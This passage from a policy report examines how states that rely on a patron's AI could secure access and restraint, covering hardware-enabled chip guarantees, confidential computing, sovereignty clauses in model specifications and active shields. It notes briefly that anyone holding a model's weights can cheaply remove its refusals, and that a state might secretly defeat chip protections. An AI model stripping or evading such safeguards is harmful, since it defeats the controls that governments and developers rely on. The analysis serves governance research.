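The guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). An owner who could set the clock back could keep using an expired licence.

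With such chips, the United States could give Japan a copy of a frontier model to run in Japan. The United States could not take the copy back or read Japan's questions, and Japan could not copy the weights or switch off the safeguards. Petrie and colleagues call this "irrevocable private black box access". The copy would still fall behind newer models, but it would be available in a crisis.

The compulsory updates could undermine this arrangement, because if only the United States could sign them, it could stop Japan's chips within three months by refusing. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a licence from any one of several states could be enough to keep chips working. If there were five such states, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 0.03%. Close allies of the patron would not decide independently, so the real risk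 would be higher. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could permanently allow certain tasks, such as running a model once the authorities have approved it as safe.

Requiring many states to approve new rules creates another danger. A state that secretly found a way around the protection could refuse to sign the fix and become the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this risk alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

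The parties also have to trust the guarantee processor's manufacturer. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, with all data passing through both and the device locking whenever their outputs differed. Countries outside the blocs could then trust the device as long as the blocs did not conspire. This might suit a state that wants to use both American and Chinese technology, but it would make chips somewhat more expensive.

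The researchers admit further limits. A thief might need to break open only one device to steal a powerful model. A chip often cannot detect whether a computation is harmful, because the harm depends on how someone later uses the result. Rules for the new chips also do nothing about older ones or secret data centres that use unprotected chips.

### What a sovereignty guarantee would promise

Aarne and Petrie suggest that this hardware could support a *sovereignty guarantee*, an assurance that one state's AI development will not threaten another's sovereignty, even if the balance of power shifts. The leading state could promise not to develop technology that would defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents, which would also protect allies that rely on another state's nuclear weapons. It could instead promise not to deploy powerful new non-nuclear weapons for attack.

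Both promises would be very hard to check. Some future technology might undermine nuclear deterrence in an unforeseen way, so inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system. In theory, the hardware could show that an autonomous drone would take part only in defence. Aarne and Petrie call this one of the most speculative ideas in their paper.

They compare this sovereignty guarantee with a *balance-of-power guarantee*, under which the leading state would limit its advantage or share its best models. Leading states would prefer to guarantee only sovereignty, because that would let them keep their lead. Lagging states would do better to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, before their bargaining power declines. A rule on sharing models could give a dependent state a tool for its own defence, whereas a sovereignty guarantee would only promise that the patron's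 progress will not threaten it.

A dependent state would also find such agreements harder to enforce than a rival would. In analysing whether the agreements would last, Aarne and Petrie assume two major blocs, each of which could resume the AI race if the other cheated. A small ally could not make a comparable threat and would have to rely on the hardware, on other members or on the patron's concern for its reputation.

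### Assurance against the patron itself

Most of the proposals so far are meant to ensure that the patron keeps helping. Dependent states also need to know that the patron will not use its advantage against them. One assurance does not imply the other. The United States could help Denmark protect its hospitals from hackers while using the same models to find ways to pressure it over Greenland. It could also respect Denmark's sovereignty and still withdraw access to the models.

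Closer cooperation can make the patron more dangerous, because a patron that helps search a country's networks for flaws may learn where that country is easiest to attack.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is meant to reduce the risk that a frightened rival starts a war to stop American AI development. The paper's ideas need some adjustment for allies, who are more likely to fear pressure over territory, trade or military bases than destruction.

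A simplified version of their model shows why a leading state's promise not to exploit its advantage is hard to believe. Suppose the state would gain V by exploiting its advantage. If it first spends m on a show of goodwill, it ends up with V − m if it later exploits its advantage and −m if it does not. Exploiting is still better by V, so the spending does not restrain it. If it instead loses m only when it breaks its promise, it gets V − m for breaking it and 0 for keeping it. Keeping the promise is then at least as good as breaking it if m is at least V.

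Powerful AI could make V enormous, and ordinary damage to a country's reputation might not outweigh it. Governments also change, so one president's sincere promise is weak evidence of what the next one will do.

This problem may be less severe between allies. A state gains much less by forcing a concession out of a partner than by dominating every rival, so a smaller penalty could be enough to deter it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, but voters might be less forgiving if the victim were an ally. When the United States or SpaceX restricted Ukraine's Starshield terminals, politicians from both American parties objected.

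### Rules for models, officials and weapons

Patell and Guest consider diplomacy useful but insufficient, because private assurances are easy to give. They also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers describe how their AI should behave. A model trained to follow such a document would be more likely to refuse an official's request to help undermine another country's independence. The government could also publish its procedure for changing the document, restrict access to models without the sovereignty clause, and audit every removal of the clause.

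Training does not make models follow their specifications reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove their refusals. The US government would also have to want a model that can refuse its orders, and its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use suggests that it does not.

Hardware could instead prevent a model from acquiring certain dangerous abilities. Patell and Guest note that this technology may take several years to develop, and that a model without obvious military skills could still speed up research that leads to new weapons.

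Some institutional checks need no new technology. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand to know more about secret weapons programmes and covert operations. The Pentagon is currently allowed to inform only a few people on each relevant congressional committee about the most sensitive programmes. Congress could forbid this for weapons developed with AI.

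Congress could also require the president to consult it before using force, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and be over within hours, so the definition might not cover it. Congress did not pass that bill, or similar ones from 2021 and 2023.

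Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would put American property or weapons beyond the government's full control. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little power, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This resembles a compute-for-access deal, except that the chips would guarantee American restraint instead of access to a model. Deciding how many chips would be enough is difficult, and a country with far superior AI might be able to take them back by force.

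They also discuss *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to recognise an attack even when someone was trying to deceive it. A geographical limit would be simpler, because the weapon would need only to detect its own location. A drone that could not operate over an ally's territory might give that ally a more useful assurance than a general promise of peaceful intentions. But the ally would need proof that the limit worked and that the patron had no drones without it.

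### What is available now

The closest existing technology to Petrie and colleagues' chips is *confidential computing*, in which hardware encrypts data and models while they are in use. It can stop a data centre's operator from reading a customer's requests, or a host from copying the weights of a supplier's model. In April 2025, Nvidia's version did not work for tasks spread across several AI chips, and the largest models need several, although the company had suggested that its next generation would. Confidential computing does not by itself stop a supplier from ending a service.

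| Measure | Status at the end of 2026 | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers, a fallback, spare chips | Available | The dependent state |
| Notice and agreed grounds for suspension | Possible now, but no known agreement on AI models includes them | The patron and the supplier |
| Compute-for-access deals | Some exist, with few published guarantees of access | The host, the developer and usually the patron |
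| Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposed | The EU's institutions |
| A pooled European and Asian project | Separate national projects, most of them years from completion | The participating states |
| Confidential computing | In commercial use, with limits | The supplier and the customer |
| Sovereignty clauses in model specifications | Developers could write them now, but cannot ensure that models obey | Developers, and governments that use the models |
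| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A design with unsolved technical problems | Chip makers and several governments |
| Active shields and chips held abroad as a guarantee | Ideas only | The patron |

A dependent state can reduce the harm from a cut-off by itself, but preventing one requires the patron's agreement. A notice period may be the easiest thing to ask for, since it requires no new technology and leaves the final decision with the patron. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty that limits AI development. He bases this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. Most of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison have longer notice periods. The notice period for withdrawing a model should instead depend on how long the customer needs to move its work.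 A well-prepared agency might need only a few days, while a government that had never tested its fallback could need months.
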